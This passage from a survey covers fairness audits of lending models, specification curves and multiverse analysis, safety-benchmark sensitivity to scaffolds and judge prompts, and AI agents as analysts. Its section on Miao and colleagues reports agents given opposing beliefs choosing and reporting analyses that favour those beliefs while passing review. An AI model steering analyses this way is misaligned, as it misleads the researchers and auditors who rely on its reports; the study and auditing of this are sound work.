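Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three public datasets. One covers employment in Alabama and another mortgage applications in New York. They describe the third as a lending task, although the models trained on it predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. In each dataset, they measured the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else.

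Checking the rule requires knowing the true gain from another model, which no real lender knows. The experiments therefore used each full dataset as the whole population and a random sample of 3,000 cases as the developer's data. For each of 45 such samples, 5,000 models of each type were trained.

Disparity often differed by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five points. This supports Black and colleagues' claim about multiplicity, at least for small datasets. After about 60 models, the true expected gain from one more had fallen to hundredths of a point. For several combinations of data and model type, it was extremely small after fewer than ten models.

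Because the true expected gain from another model is unknown, the stopping rule uses an upper limit on it, and so typically continued for tens of models too long. It did worse for logistic regression and on the mortgage data, which may be because the limit was far above the true gain. Logistic regression models on the mortgage data had an average disparity of 30 points, with a standard deviation of 2.1. If the disparities follow a normal distribution, the best of 61 models has a disparity of about 25 points, and the true expected gain from another is about 0.01 points. But the rule allows for an improvement of up to 25 points, so its limit on the expected gain is about 2.8 points. Getting that limit down to 0.1 points would take more than 2,000 models.

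The figure of 60 models should not become a legal standard. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to differ less, which would reduce the gain from retraining. Larger models also cost more to train. A model in these experiments cost about $0.00004, so even a very small expected gain could justify training another.

### What the stopping rule can certify

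A lender could show a court the result of this rule as a certificate that it had searched enough. The certificate applies only to the training procedure that the lender fixed. If the lender retrains logistic regression on the same 20 features with different random seeds, the models may be nearly identical, and it can truthfully certify that training another one would hardly help. It still wouldn't know whether a decision tree, or a model without postcodes, would be less discriminatory. Hays and colleagues allow the procedure to pick randomly among model types and settings, which makes the certificate broader. However, the rule doesn't cover a search in which earlier results guide later training, as they usually would in a skilled developer's search.

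It also limits only the gain from *one* more model, so a fairer model may still exist. Suppose one in 1,000 of the procedure's models has no disparity and the rest have a disparity of 5 points. After 61 models, there is a 94% chance that the lender hasn't found a fair one, and the expected gain from another model is only 0.005 points. But 3,000 more models would have a 95% chance of including a fair one, and would cost 12 cents at the experiments' cost per model.

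With limited test data, the lender sees only measured disparities, so the winner's curse applies. Suppose the current best model has a measured disparity of 4 points but a true disparity of 8, and the model that replaces it has a measured and true disparity of 3. The switch reduces the measured disparity by 1 point and the true disparity by 5. To rule out, on average, real gains larger than the measured ones, Hays and colleagues assume that the *selection effect*, the gap between the best model's true and measured disparity, does not shrink as new models take the lead. The inequality in their formula for this assumption is reversed, so the proof fails as printed, but it holds under the assumption they describe in words.

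The assumption matters in practice. With exact disparities, the limit failed fewer than ten times across all of Hays and colleagues' simulations, which included 225,000 runs for each combination of data and model type. With measured disparities, it failed in up to 38% of runs for ordinary models and up to 48% for models trained with fairness software, against a target of 5%. On the mortgage data it almost never failed. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to their artificial set-up, where a limited pool of models makes the selection effect fluctuate. Their check of this explanation is not convincing because it uses the same reversed inequality. An auditor should ask for a large test set, which makes the selection effect small whichever way it changes.

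Even a valid certificate doesn't show that the chosen model is fair. In the mortgage example, the lender could train 2,000 models, have good reason to stop, and still have a gap of more than 20 points.

### Proving that no better model exists

For simple models, Gillis and colleagues can replace sampling with an exhaustive search. They search all *linear* classifiers, which add up weighted features and approve anyone above a cutoff. An acceptable alternative must not refuse a larger share of the applicants who would repay than the lender's current model does, or approve a larger share of those who would default. Their program finds the acceptable model with the smallest disparity. It either returns a fairer model than the lender's or proves that no acceptable linear model is fairer on the data.

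The two conditions protect the lender better than a requirement of equal accuracy. Suppose the current model wrongly refuses 50 good borrowers and wrongly approves 50 bad ones, while an alternative wrongly refuses 20 and wrongly approves 80. Both make 100 mistakes, so they are equally accurate. But if a good loan earns $1,000 in interest and a bad one loses $10,000, switching to the alternative would earn the lender $30,000 more in interest and lose it $300,000 more on bad loans.

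On real consumer finance data, Gillis and colleagues found less discriminatory alternatives across the prediction tasks. A plaintiff could use such an alternative as evidence at the third step, whereas a stopping certificate helps only the defendant. A proof that no such alternative exists is stronger than a certificate because it covers every model in the class, however rare. But it doesn't cover random forests or neural networks, and it applies to only one dataset. If the lender trained its current model on the same data, that model's error rates will look lower than they would be on new applicants, and an alternative that would do equally well on those applicants may fail the conditions. The auditor should compare the models on held-out data as well.

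### Alternatives found in hindsight

A plaintiff searches after the lender has used its model, and can see who applied in the meantime. Laufer and colleagues show that this makes it too easy to find an "alternative". A court might measure accuracy on the data the lender had when it built the model and disparity on the people who applied later. The following rule then gets a perfect score on both:

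- Among the people in the original data, approve exactly those who repaid.
- Approve everyone who applied later.

No court would accept this rule, but Laufer and colleagues argue that no clear line separates it from ordinary machine learning. A model that copies the outcome of the most similar past borrower also makes no mistakes on the data used to build it. Developers normally catch such models by testing them on held-out data, but by the time of a lawsuit the plaintiff may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to consider how an alternative would probably perform on new applicants, partly by checking whether it is much more complex than the lender's model.

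A court could sometimes do better by having the plaintiff submit a finished model and then running it on the next few thousand applicants. This would show the model's approval rates for each group immediately. Its accuracy would be harder to measure, because loans can take years to default and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the plaintiff's model passes, that would be a good reason for the lender to change its model, but weaker evidence that the lender should have found the alternative years earlier, with less data.

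### What lenders do

Outsiders rarely see how lenders search, because regulators keep their examinations confidential. Black and colleagues use one exception, the fair lending monitorship of the online lender Upstart, as a case study in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Upturn and elsewhere, draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. They came from dozens of organizations, but none were from smaller lenders or state regulators.

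Most participants who described a search said their main method was *drop-one analysis*, in which the lender removes one feature at a time and retrains the model. With 20 features, this yields 20 alternatives. A few described training thousands of models and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1–2% of the best. An engineer at one such firm said that it spent a set amount on a set number of models, and that this met its "need to show that we could not have done any better", but a budget alone can't show that. If the firm drew its models from a fixed random procedure, an auditor could use Hays and colleagues' limit to work out how much another model might have helped.

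The number of models matters little if the lender rejects every alternative. A former regulator described several companies as "0 change", meaning that they accepted no loss of performance. A lender that followed this rule after picking the most accurate of its 1,000 models would reject the other 999, however small their disparities, unless one was equally accurate. Another participant had heard modellers argue that a difference of 0.000001 in a performance score was meaningful. With 10,000 test cases, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so even far larger differences could easily be due to chance. Some participants also found it inconsistent that a firm would let a model's performance drift down by 2.5–5% before retraining it, but refuse the same loss to reduce a disparity.

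Worries about disparate treatment restrict the search further. Many lenders don't let modellers see data on race or even the results of fairness tests, so modellers may learn only that they have to change something. One firm gave its modellers an automatic bias estimator but capped the number of runs, because someone who ran it 150 times might work out demographic information. If the cap were ten runs and the lowest disparity found were 5 points, the upper limit on the expected gain from an eleventh model would still be 2.2 points.

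Participants said that lenders searched for less discriminatory models mainly because regulators examined them, and that lenders worried less about private lawsuits. One engineer said many institutions mostly wanted a "credible performance" of a search to show the regulator. The interviews took place before the CFPB dropped disparate impact from its regulation, so the lenders they describe still expected an examiner to ask about alternatives.

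## Specification curves for fairness and safety results

A lender that has searched for a fairer model and chosen one still has to report how large the model's disparity is, and that figure depends on which applications the lender counts, how it groups the applicants and what period it covers. A *specification* is one complete set of choices about data, measures, model and scoring, and it yields one result. A *specification curve* shows the results of all reasonable specifications, sorted by size, with the choices behind each.

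In an invented example, a lender must report the gap between two groups' refusal rates. Three analysis choices with two options each give eight specifications.

| Gap in refusal rates | Withdrawn applications | Joint applications | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | Left out | Included | Three years |
| 0.7 points | Left out | Included | One year |
| 1.1 points | Left out | Left out | Three years |
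| 1.3 points | Left out | Left out | One year |
| 5.1 points | Counted as refusals | Included | One year |
| 5.4 points | Counted as refusals | Left out | Three years |
| 5.8 points | Counted as refusals | Included | Three years |
| 6.2 points | Counted as refusals | Left out | One year |

The lender could report a gap of 0.4 points or 6.2 points for the same model and defend either figure. In the table, the treatment of joint applications and the choice of period hardly change the gap, but it is above 5 points whenever the analyst counts withdrawn applications as refusals.

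### The three steps

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, set out the method in three steps:

1. List every decision the analysis requires and the reasonable options for each, then form all the combinations. A reasonable specification fits the theory being tested, should be statistically valid, and does not repeat another one. An analyst who has included log(x + 1), for example, has no reason to add log(x + 1.1).
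2. Run every specification and plot the results from smallest to largest. Below each result, mark the choices that produced it.
3. Test the curve as a whole, by comparing it with the curves that the same specifications produce on data in which the effect is absent.

Simonsohn and colleagues tried this on a disputed claim by Jung and colleagues (2014) that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They identified five decisions in the analysis: which storms to leave out, how to measure a name's femininity, what to adjust for, which type of regression to use, and whether the name should matter for every storm or mainly for the destructive ones. Jung and colleagues had dropped the two deadliest storms, which left 92, but dropping one or none would also have been defensible. The reasonable options combined into 1,728 specifications.

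The estimated effect of a feminine hurricane name ranged from one death fewer to 12 more, with a median of 1.63 more. The effect had the sign that Jung and colleagues predicted in 1,704 specifications, but was statistically significant in only 37 of them. The journal that published the study had already published four critiques, each with an analysis that did not find the effect. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that nearly 1,700 specifications could have supported such a critique, and 37 could have supported a reply defending the original result.

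For the third step, they treated the names as randomly assigned and shuffled them among the storms. Shuffling breaks any link between names and deaths and leaves the rest of the data as it was. They ran all 1,728 specifications on each of 500 shuffled datasets. In 425 of those datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the p-value for the whole curve is 425/500, or 0.85. If every specification had a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, names with no effect on deaths would produce about 86 significant results on average.

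The shuffled data are necessary because the specifications all use the same storms. If a few deadly storms happen to have feminine names, nearly every specification will show a positive effect. The agreement among 1,704 of 1,728 specifications is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, with a p-value of 0.156.

A second example held up much better. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names and found that applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls back. Across 90 specifications, the median difference in callback rates was 3.1 percentage points, and 85 of the results were significant. None of the 500 shuffled datasets produced as many significant results.

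### A multiverse of fairness scores

*Multiverse analysis* is a similar method that also comes from psychology. The original version, by Steegen and colleagues, varies how the analyst prepares the data, such as which cases to drop and how to group ages, and repeats the analysis on every resulting dataset. A specification curve also varies the statistical model and tests all the results together. The two methods overlap a good deal in practice, since both show which choices affect the results.

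Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) adapted multiverse analysis to fairness in *One Model Many Scores*. Their models predict which low-income Americans under 65 have public health insurance. They score each model by its *equalized odds difference*, which compares racial groups on two rates: the share of people with public insurance whom the model correctly identifies, and the share of people without it whom the model wrongly labels as having it. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups, and ranges from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair).

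They varied nine design decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Leave out race, sex, both or neither as predictors | 4 |
| Which small racial groups to drop from the data | 5 |
| Whether to rescale the variables | 2 |
| How to group ages | 4 |
| How to group incomes | 4 |
| How to code categories as numbers | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| How to balance the training and test data | 4 |
| Cutoff for a positive prediction | 3 |

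Multiplying the options gives 61,440 combinations. Developers make some of these choices without considering an alternative, for example when they transform an income column because that is common practice. Simson and colleagues use a *functional analysis of variance* to find which choices affect the fairness score most. This method divides the variation in the scores among the choices and their interactions.

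Measuring how much each decision matters requires results from across the whole grid. Most software that tunes models searches adaptively, concentrating its runs on settings that have already done well, so its log gives a distorted measure. An auditor who receives the log of a lender's search for a fairer model should ask whether the search was adaptive.

The design grid describes 61,440 ways to build a model. A lender that has already built one needs to know how much its fairness score depends on the evaluation. In a separate analysis, Simson and colleagues varied whether to compare racial groups one by one or as a majority and a minority, whether to leave small groups out of the test, and which of seven populations to test on. The populations include everyone, only Los Angeles, only San Francisco, and only the most privileged area. This gives 28 ways to score one finished model with the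 same fairness metric, and they found that such choices can produce vastly different scores. Meding and Hagendorff had already shown that someone can make a model look fair by switching between metrics.

For example, suppose a model correctly identifies 70% of covered white people, 72% of 1,000 covered people in a second group, 68% of 300 in a third and 40% of 100 in a fourth, with equal false positive rates across the groups. If the analyst compares all four groups separately, the largest gap is 32 points. Leaving out the smallest group reduces the largest gap to 4 points. If the analyst instead merges the three minority groups, their combined rate is 69% and the gap is about 1 point.

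Testing a national model only in the country's most privileged area would be hard to defend, so that option doesn't belong in a specification curve as Simonsohn and colleagues define it. It is still useful in a grid meant to show how far a dishonest developer could push the score.

An auditor can also test a fairness multiverse jointly. The auditor shuffles the race labels among people with the same true outcome, which removes any link between race and the model's errors, and then reruns every reasonable evaluation. This is useful because the equalized odds difference, like the gaps in Black and colleagues' experiments, is usually above zero even for a fair model.

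### A safety result that held in all 18 specifications

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) uses specification curves in a preregistered study of *scaffolds*, the software that puts a language model through extra steps or divides its work among several calls. The analysis covers 60,112 answers that six models gave to questions from four safety benchmarks, either directly or through one of three scaffolds. In the *map-reduce* scaffold, the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise once.

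Pooled over the benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 68.6% for map-reduce and 75.0% for multi-agent. The primary curve tested these differences in 18 specifications, which combine three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating answers the scoring program could not read. Map-reduce was significantly worse than direct use in all 18.

Varying the models was a serious test of this result because two of the three sets left out either Claude Opus 4.6 or DeepSeek V3.2, the models that map-reduce harmed most. Neither model was therefore solely responsible for the result. Varying the benchmarks was an easier test, as the results by benchmark show.

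| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Change with map-reduce | Change with multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | −19.3 points | +4.1 points |
| BBQ | Answering without social bias | −8.3 points | −7.6 points |
| Sycophancy | Not adopting the user's opinion | +0.4 points | +2.1 points |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing only dangerous requests | About +8 points | −0.5 points |
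| All four | | −7.3 points | −0.8 points |

Some specifications in the primary curve left out sycophancy or XSTest and OR-Bench, where map-reduce did no harm on average, but all of them included TruthfulQA and BBQ. Without TruthfulQA, the pooled loss would be only about 1.5 points. The loss also varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 each losing about 15 points while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro gained almost 1. Eighteen significant results therefore do not mean that map-reduce makes every model less safe, or any model less safe in every respect.

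The curve also can't show the effect of anything that stayed the same in every specification. Gringras at first calculated the standard errors without accounting for repeated questions. Correcting this changed 13 of the 54 verdicts on the three scaffolds from non-significant to significant, though none of the 13 concerned map-reduce.

The answer format matters more. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models matched questions with and without answer options. Without options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and scores rose by 5.7 points on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ. The top model on sycophancy also changed, from GPT-5.2 with options to Claude Opus 4.6 without them. Some of these differences may come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the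 others.

Format also helps to explain the harm from map-reduce. The final call receives the answer options, but the calls that answer the sub-questions almost never do. When Gringras gave every call the options, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. For the four that recovered, much of the harm may be specific to multiple-choice tests, which all 18 specifications used.

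### Why most specifications contradicted the main estimate

Gringras also ran an exploratory curve of 384 specifications, which varied nine choices and used five models. The multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety in 74.2% of them, whereas the main estimate is a loss of 0.8 points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.5). Gringras reports this conflict without explaining it, but the benchmark results suggest a cause.

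The multi-agent scaffold improved scores on TruthfulQA and sycophancy but lowered them on BBQ. Half of the BBQ questions come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The critic raised accuracy on these from 96.8% to 98.6%. On the other half, whose passages do contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic seems to push models towards "unknown" whether or not they have enough information.

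Leaving BBQ out turns the pooled change from −0.8 points to about +2.3. Keeping only the BBQ questions whose answer is "unknown" gives about +2.2. The choice of models makes less difference: excluding Mistral Large 2, which Gringras added after registering the plan and which lost 3.9 points with this scaffold, gives about −0.2. Most of the 384 specifications may therefore show an improvement because many of them leave out BBQ or give it less weight. Confirming this would require checking which choices separate the 285 specifications with a significant improvement from the other 99.

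If this explanation is right, the two curves differ because they measure different things. The multi-agent scaffold makes models more truthful but worse at reading a passage about people from different social groups, so an average of the two effects describes neither. The pooled result passes an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, although the BBQ score fell by 7.6 points.

The registered plan called for 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and 500 permutations. Gringras ran analyses with 18 and 384 specifications, and reports how many were significant but no joint test. A joint test would be easy to add because it requires no new answers from the models. The analyst would toss a coin for each question to decide whether to swap its direct and scaffolded results, then rerun every specification on the swapped data.

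No such test would find an error in the scoring program. When Gringras tried out commercial agent frameworks, the scoring program sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" for a choice of option I. One framework tended to write full sentences and another gave single letters, so the error widened the gap between them on a test of factual recall from 15 points to 48. Gringras found the mistake by reading the raw answers next to their scores, not from the specification curve.

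### Twelve ways to instruct a judge

Many safety benchmarks use a language model as a judge, which reads another model's answer and labels it harmful or not. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the judge's prompt affects the results. Six models each responded once to the 400 requests for harmful content in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4-6 then judged the same responses under 12 prompts.

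The prompts all used the same definition of harm. Half told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and the other half asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group gave the judge an expert persona. Zhang wrote three paraphrases of the prompt for each of the four combinations.

DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge prompt, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of the variation came from the prompt's wording. With claim-by-claim assessment and an expert persona, three wordings of the prompt gave DeepSeek V3 rates of 15.3%, 13.3% and 33.3%. The wording that gave 33.3% called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while one of the other two called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

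This result shows a weakness in the rule against redundant specifications. An analyst who applied the rule before seeing any results would probably have kept only one of the three versions, treating them as duplicates like log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1). The curve would then not have shown the 20-point difference. Analysts have to test whether two versions of an instruction to a language model are redundant.

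Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt is right. DeepSeek V3's true rate by HarmBench's intended standard could be near either end of the range or outside it. Averaging the 12 rates wouldn't solve this, because all the prompts could share an error. The judge was also one of the six models under test.

DeepSeek V3 looks less safe than GPT-4.1 under every prompt, because its lowest rate is more than twice GPT-4.1's highest. But the ranking of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 depends on the prompt, so a developer could pick the wording that put its own model ahead.

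The harmful-response rate differed between prompts by up to 39.6 points on the 100 requests that involve copyright, but by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. To work out which results are right, a developer could settle that question in its policy and then have people label the 600 copyright responses instead of all 2,400.

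### Objections to pooling specifications

Someone has to decide which specifications are reasonable, and that person may want a particular result. Simonsohn and colleagues accept this, writing that only an expert can draw up the list, that different experts will draw up different lists, and that nobody will think of every valid analysis. They argue that the method still improves on reporting a handful of results, because it is harder to manipulate a whole family of analyses unnoticed. They also suggest registering the list in advance. When two experts still disagree, comparing their curves shows whether they disagree about which analyses are valid or only reported different results from similar lists.

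This defence works best when critics can add to the list of analyses. In the hurricane dispute, almost any change to the original analysis made the effect non-significant, so readers did not have to decide which critic was right about the statistics. A lender that draws up its own list and shows an auditor only the curve has moved the selection from choosing one analysis to choosing which analyses to list. The auditor should ask which analyses the lender rejected and why, and run some of them.

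Pooling specifications that answer different questions is also a mistake. A lender might refuse one group 8 percentage points more often than another, but only 1 point more often among applicants with the same income. The first figure measures what happens to the two groups, the second measures how the lender treats similar applicants, and their median of 4.5 points measures neither. Simonsohn and colleagues recognize that adjusting for another variable often changes what an effect means, and say that their method should reduce the influence of arbitrary choices, not of theory. Their own lists are less strict, since the hurricane specifications adjust for different variables and the résumé specifications include some with only men and some with only women. A separate curve for each question avoids the problem. Gringras partly does this by treating the results for each benchmark as primary.

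The share of specifications that agree depends on how finely someone divides the options, so it isn't a probability. Gringras's 74.2% doesn't mean that the multi-agent scaffold has a 74% chance of improving safety. In the lender's table, half of the specifications show a gap above 5 points. If the lender lists three slightly different ways to leave out withdrawn applications instead of one, there are 16 specifications and only a quarter show such a gap, even though the applicants are the same. AI agents make it easier to pad the list this way because they can now generate many analyses with little effort.

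Even complete agreement among specifications can be weak evidence. In the résumé study, all 90 specifications showed fewer callbacks for Black names. The p-value for that agreement was 0.125, which implies that about a quarter of the shuffled datasets also had 90 results with the same sign. The evidence of discrimination came instead from the size and significance of the effects. The joint test is meant to make this distinction, but it is also open to dispute.

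A specification curve has no single natural summary. Simonsohn and colleagues used three: the median effect, the share of results with the dominant sign, and the share that also reached significance. For another claim from the résumé study, that Black applicants gain less from a better résumé, the p-values were 0.030, 0.13 and 0.162, and Simonsohn and colleagues call its robustness "less clear". An analyst who could choose among the three summaries afterwards would be searching again. Registering one in advance would avoid this. Under Holm's procedure, which corrects for testing all three, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0167, so none of these is significant.

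A small p-value from the test also doesn't show that any particular specification is correct, so a developer can't use it to defend the most favourable point on the curve.

Shuffling works only when the data could equally well have been in another order, as when an experimenter assigns names at random. A lender's borrowers don't meet this condition, because phone contracts may be correlated with age and income. Shuffling the contracts would break those correlations too, and the analyst could then mistake an effect of income for an effect of contracts. For such data, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrap methods, in which the analyst resamples the data under the assumption of no effect. These methods are a reasonable substitute, but they lack the exact guarantee of shuffling and can't correct for unmeasured causes.

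### Reading a stable curve and a mixed one

When every reasonable specification gives about the same result, an auditor can reject the common accusation that the developer got the result by choosing among those specifications. Before relying on the result, the auditor should list what the specifications had in common, such as the answer format, the judge, the source of the labels and the scoring program, then change the one most likely to affect the result. She should also read a sample of raw cases. If the developer chose the specifications after seeing the results, the auditor should add some of her own.

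Estimates can also be similar across specifications but too small to matter, so the auditor should compare their range with the largest acceptable disparity instead of counting significant results.

If a curve is mixed, she should first check whether the estimates differ or only their significance. Specifications that use fewer cases have wider intervals, so half the results can be significant and half not, even when every estimate is close to 3 points. In that case, she needs more data.

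If the estimates differ, the auditor should look for the choice that makes them differ. If that choice is arbitrary, like the wording of a judge's prompt, neither the developer nor a critic can rely on the end of the range that suits them. For example, if equally good prompts put a model's harmful-response rate at 13% and 37%, the developer can't claim that it is below 20%, at least until people have labelled enough responses to show which prompt is more accurate.

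At other times the choice is between different questions, each of which needs its own answer, and a majority vote among specifications would hide this. In the lender's table, the size of the gap depends on whether withdrawn applications are really refusals. The gap is about 1 point if applicants withdrew because they had found a cheaper loan elsewhere, and between 5 and 6 points if staff told them not to bother applying. The auditor can find out by phoning a sample of the people who withdrew.

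## Analyses searched and reported by AI agents

An expert drawing up a specification curve by hand has to list the reasonable analyses and run them all. Both steps take little human effort with AI agents, language models that write and run code on their own. Auditors can use these agents to map the possible analyses of a dataset, and developers can use them to search for an analysis that gives the answer they want.

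### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues tested whether a stated belief would change what AI agents reported. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and picked one to report. The researchers chose four questions on which researchers disagree: how immigration affects public support for welfare, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influences body weight. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposing one. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same data, and nobody told them to reach a particular result.

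On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with people, because 42 research teams whose stances on immigration were known had already analysed the same surveys. Each team estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, the estimates from pro-immigration teams were 2.8 percentage points higher than those from anti-immigration teams. Among the agents, the gap was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. On the other three questions, the agents' reports also differed in the direction of their assigned beliefs.

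Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points. Since both groups had the same shuffled data, their choices of analysis must have produced that gap.

On the real data, the two groups of agents differed even more in statistical significance. Their average z-scores were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

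Miao and colleagues describe this as the effect of belief alone, but their instructions also told each agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible and asked it to recall its perspective before every round of analysis.

### How the gap opened

Each agent ran ten models in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same estimates on all four questions. Their estimates moved apart as they chose what to try next, and moved further apart when each agent picked one of its 100 models to report.

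In the logs from the first of these steps, exploration, one anti-immigration agent found a negative link between immigration and support for welfare and recorded it as a result. A pro-immigration agent found essentially the same link, suspected that differences between countries were distorting it, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. This concern was reasonable, but it applied equally to the first agent's result, and the first agent did not address it.

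Pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents also favoured different measures of immigration. Some models used the *stock* of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad), and others used the *flow* of recent arrivals. With other choices held constant, using stocks cut the odds of a positive estimate by about 90%, while using flows multiplied them by about five. Pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using flows compared with anti-immigration agents.

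### Why reviewers passed the reports

An AI reviewer running on a different model found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports. Experts with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of them, with three experts per report, and at least two of the three passed the report in 31 cases. The pass rates for opposing beliefs did not differ significantly.

The reviewers saw a summary of the reported analysis but not the other 99 analyses. Their instructions also said that choosing a different reasonable measure or sample was not a mistake. They could therefore catch a bad analysis, but not a reasonable one that an agent had picked because of its result.

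The AI reviewer agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). This is weak support for replacing human review with AI review. If the AI passed 86% of those 40 reports, as it did overall, its agreement with the experts was about what chance would produce, since two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree about 70% of the time.

### The m-value

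Miao and colleagues propose a number that shows how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could have run. Let D be the data, A an analysis, and T(D, A) the result, such as an estimate or a z-score. For a reported result t₀, the two-sided *m-value* is

$$m(t_0) = 2\min\left\{\Pr_{A \sim \Pi}\left[T(D,A) \le t_0\right],\ \Pr_{A \sim \Pi}\left[T(D,A) \ge t_0\right]\right\} ,$$

where Π describes which defensible analyses an analyst might choose, and how often. If 30 of 2,000 defensible analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 30/2,000, or 0.03.

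The usual two-sided p-value for the reported analysis A₀ is

$$p = \Pr_{D' \sim H_0}\left[\,|T(D',A_0)| \ge |t_0|\,\right] ,$$

where D′ stands for new datasets drawn under the null hypothesis H₀. The p-value keeps the analysis fixed and varies the data, whereas the m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. A result can have a tiny p-value and also a tiny m-value, which means that chance would rarely produce it under that analysis and that few other analyses would produce it from the same data.

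To estimate Π, Miao and colleagues use a method they call the *agentic bootstrap*:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and of one with no stated belief.
2. Many agents analyse the data in each role, and the software logs every model they fit, including those they don't report.
3. Other agents review the logged analyses and discard those with major errors.
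4. The auditor finds where the reported result falls among the rest.

For the immigration question, 60 runs cost about $100 in total and yielded 4,392 analyses, 71% of which gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of effect sizes spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

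### How unusual the human results were

The human teams with a known stance reported 897 analyses. If these were random draws from the agents' pool, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Miao and colleagues also report that 40% of the statistically significant human analyses had an m-value below 0.05.

The 40% should not be compared with 5%. An m-value below 0.05 requires a z-score below −5.3 or above 2.9, so nearly all analyses with one are significant, and leaving out non-significant analyses raises the share with such m-values for any analyst. Among the agents' significant analyses, that share was 16.7%. The human share was 2.4 times as high, compared with 2.7 times for all analyses.

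Miao and colleagues consider this excess consistent with substantial selective reporting. However, about 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never fitted. If the other 80% fell in the extremes at the expected rate of 5%, nearly half of the analyses using that type of model would have to be extreme to bring the total to 13.5%. That share is high, but the difference in methods could explain at least part of the excess. The teams also reported about 21 analyses each, so a few teams with unusual methods could have a large influence on the total.

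### Who decides which analyses count

An m-value depends on the mix of agents in the pool. Suppose 4% of analyses by anti-immigration agents are at least as negative as a reported result, compared with 1% of those by pro-immigration and neutral agents. With equal numbers of all three types, the m-value is 0.04. Without the anti-immigration agents it is 0.02, and with only those agents it is 0.08. An auditor who chose the mix after seeing the report could move the result across a threshold of 0.05.

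The choice of model can matter too. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the pool with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the two pools agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a pool in which no m-value was below 0.05 would have agreed with the original for 86.5%.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) give an example where the model matters much more. They asked 150 Claude agents how trading in a large US share fund had changed over ten years. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6%. Only the share count was used by 34 of 35 Codex agents, compared with 60 of the Claude agents. A reported rise of 6% would therefore be typical among Claude agents but very unusual among Codex agents.

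All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a straight-line trend. None worked with relative changes, although 58% of the human teams did in the study that inspired the experiment. Gao and Xiao think the wording of the instructions may be partly responsible. A pool of analyses built from these agents would make a common human method look unusual.

One alternative is to list the choices before anyone sees a result. In a second part of their study, Gao and Xiao had one agent list the possible choices for a published paper, a second reject the invalid ones, and a third run a fixed set of combinations. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another valid definition. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies a similar method to 324 papers and also fixes the list before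 estimating any alternative. Fixing the list first prevents agents from steering towards a result, but the list omits any analysis that no agent thought of.

### Typical results that are wrong

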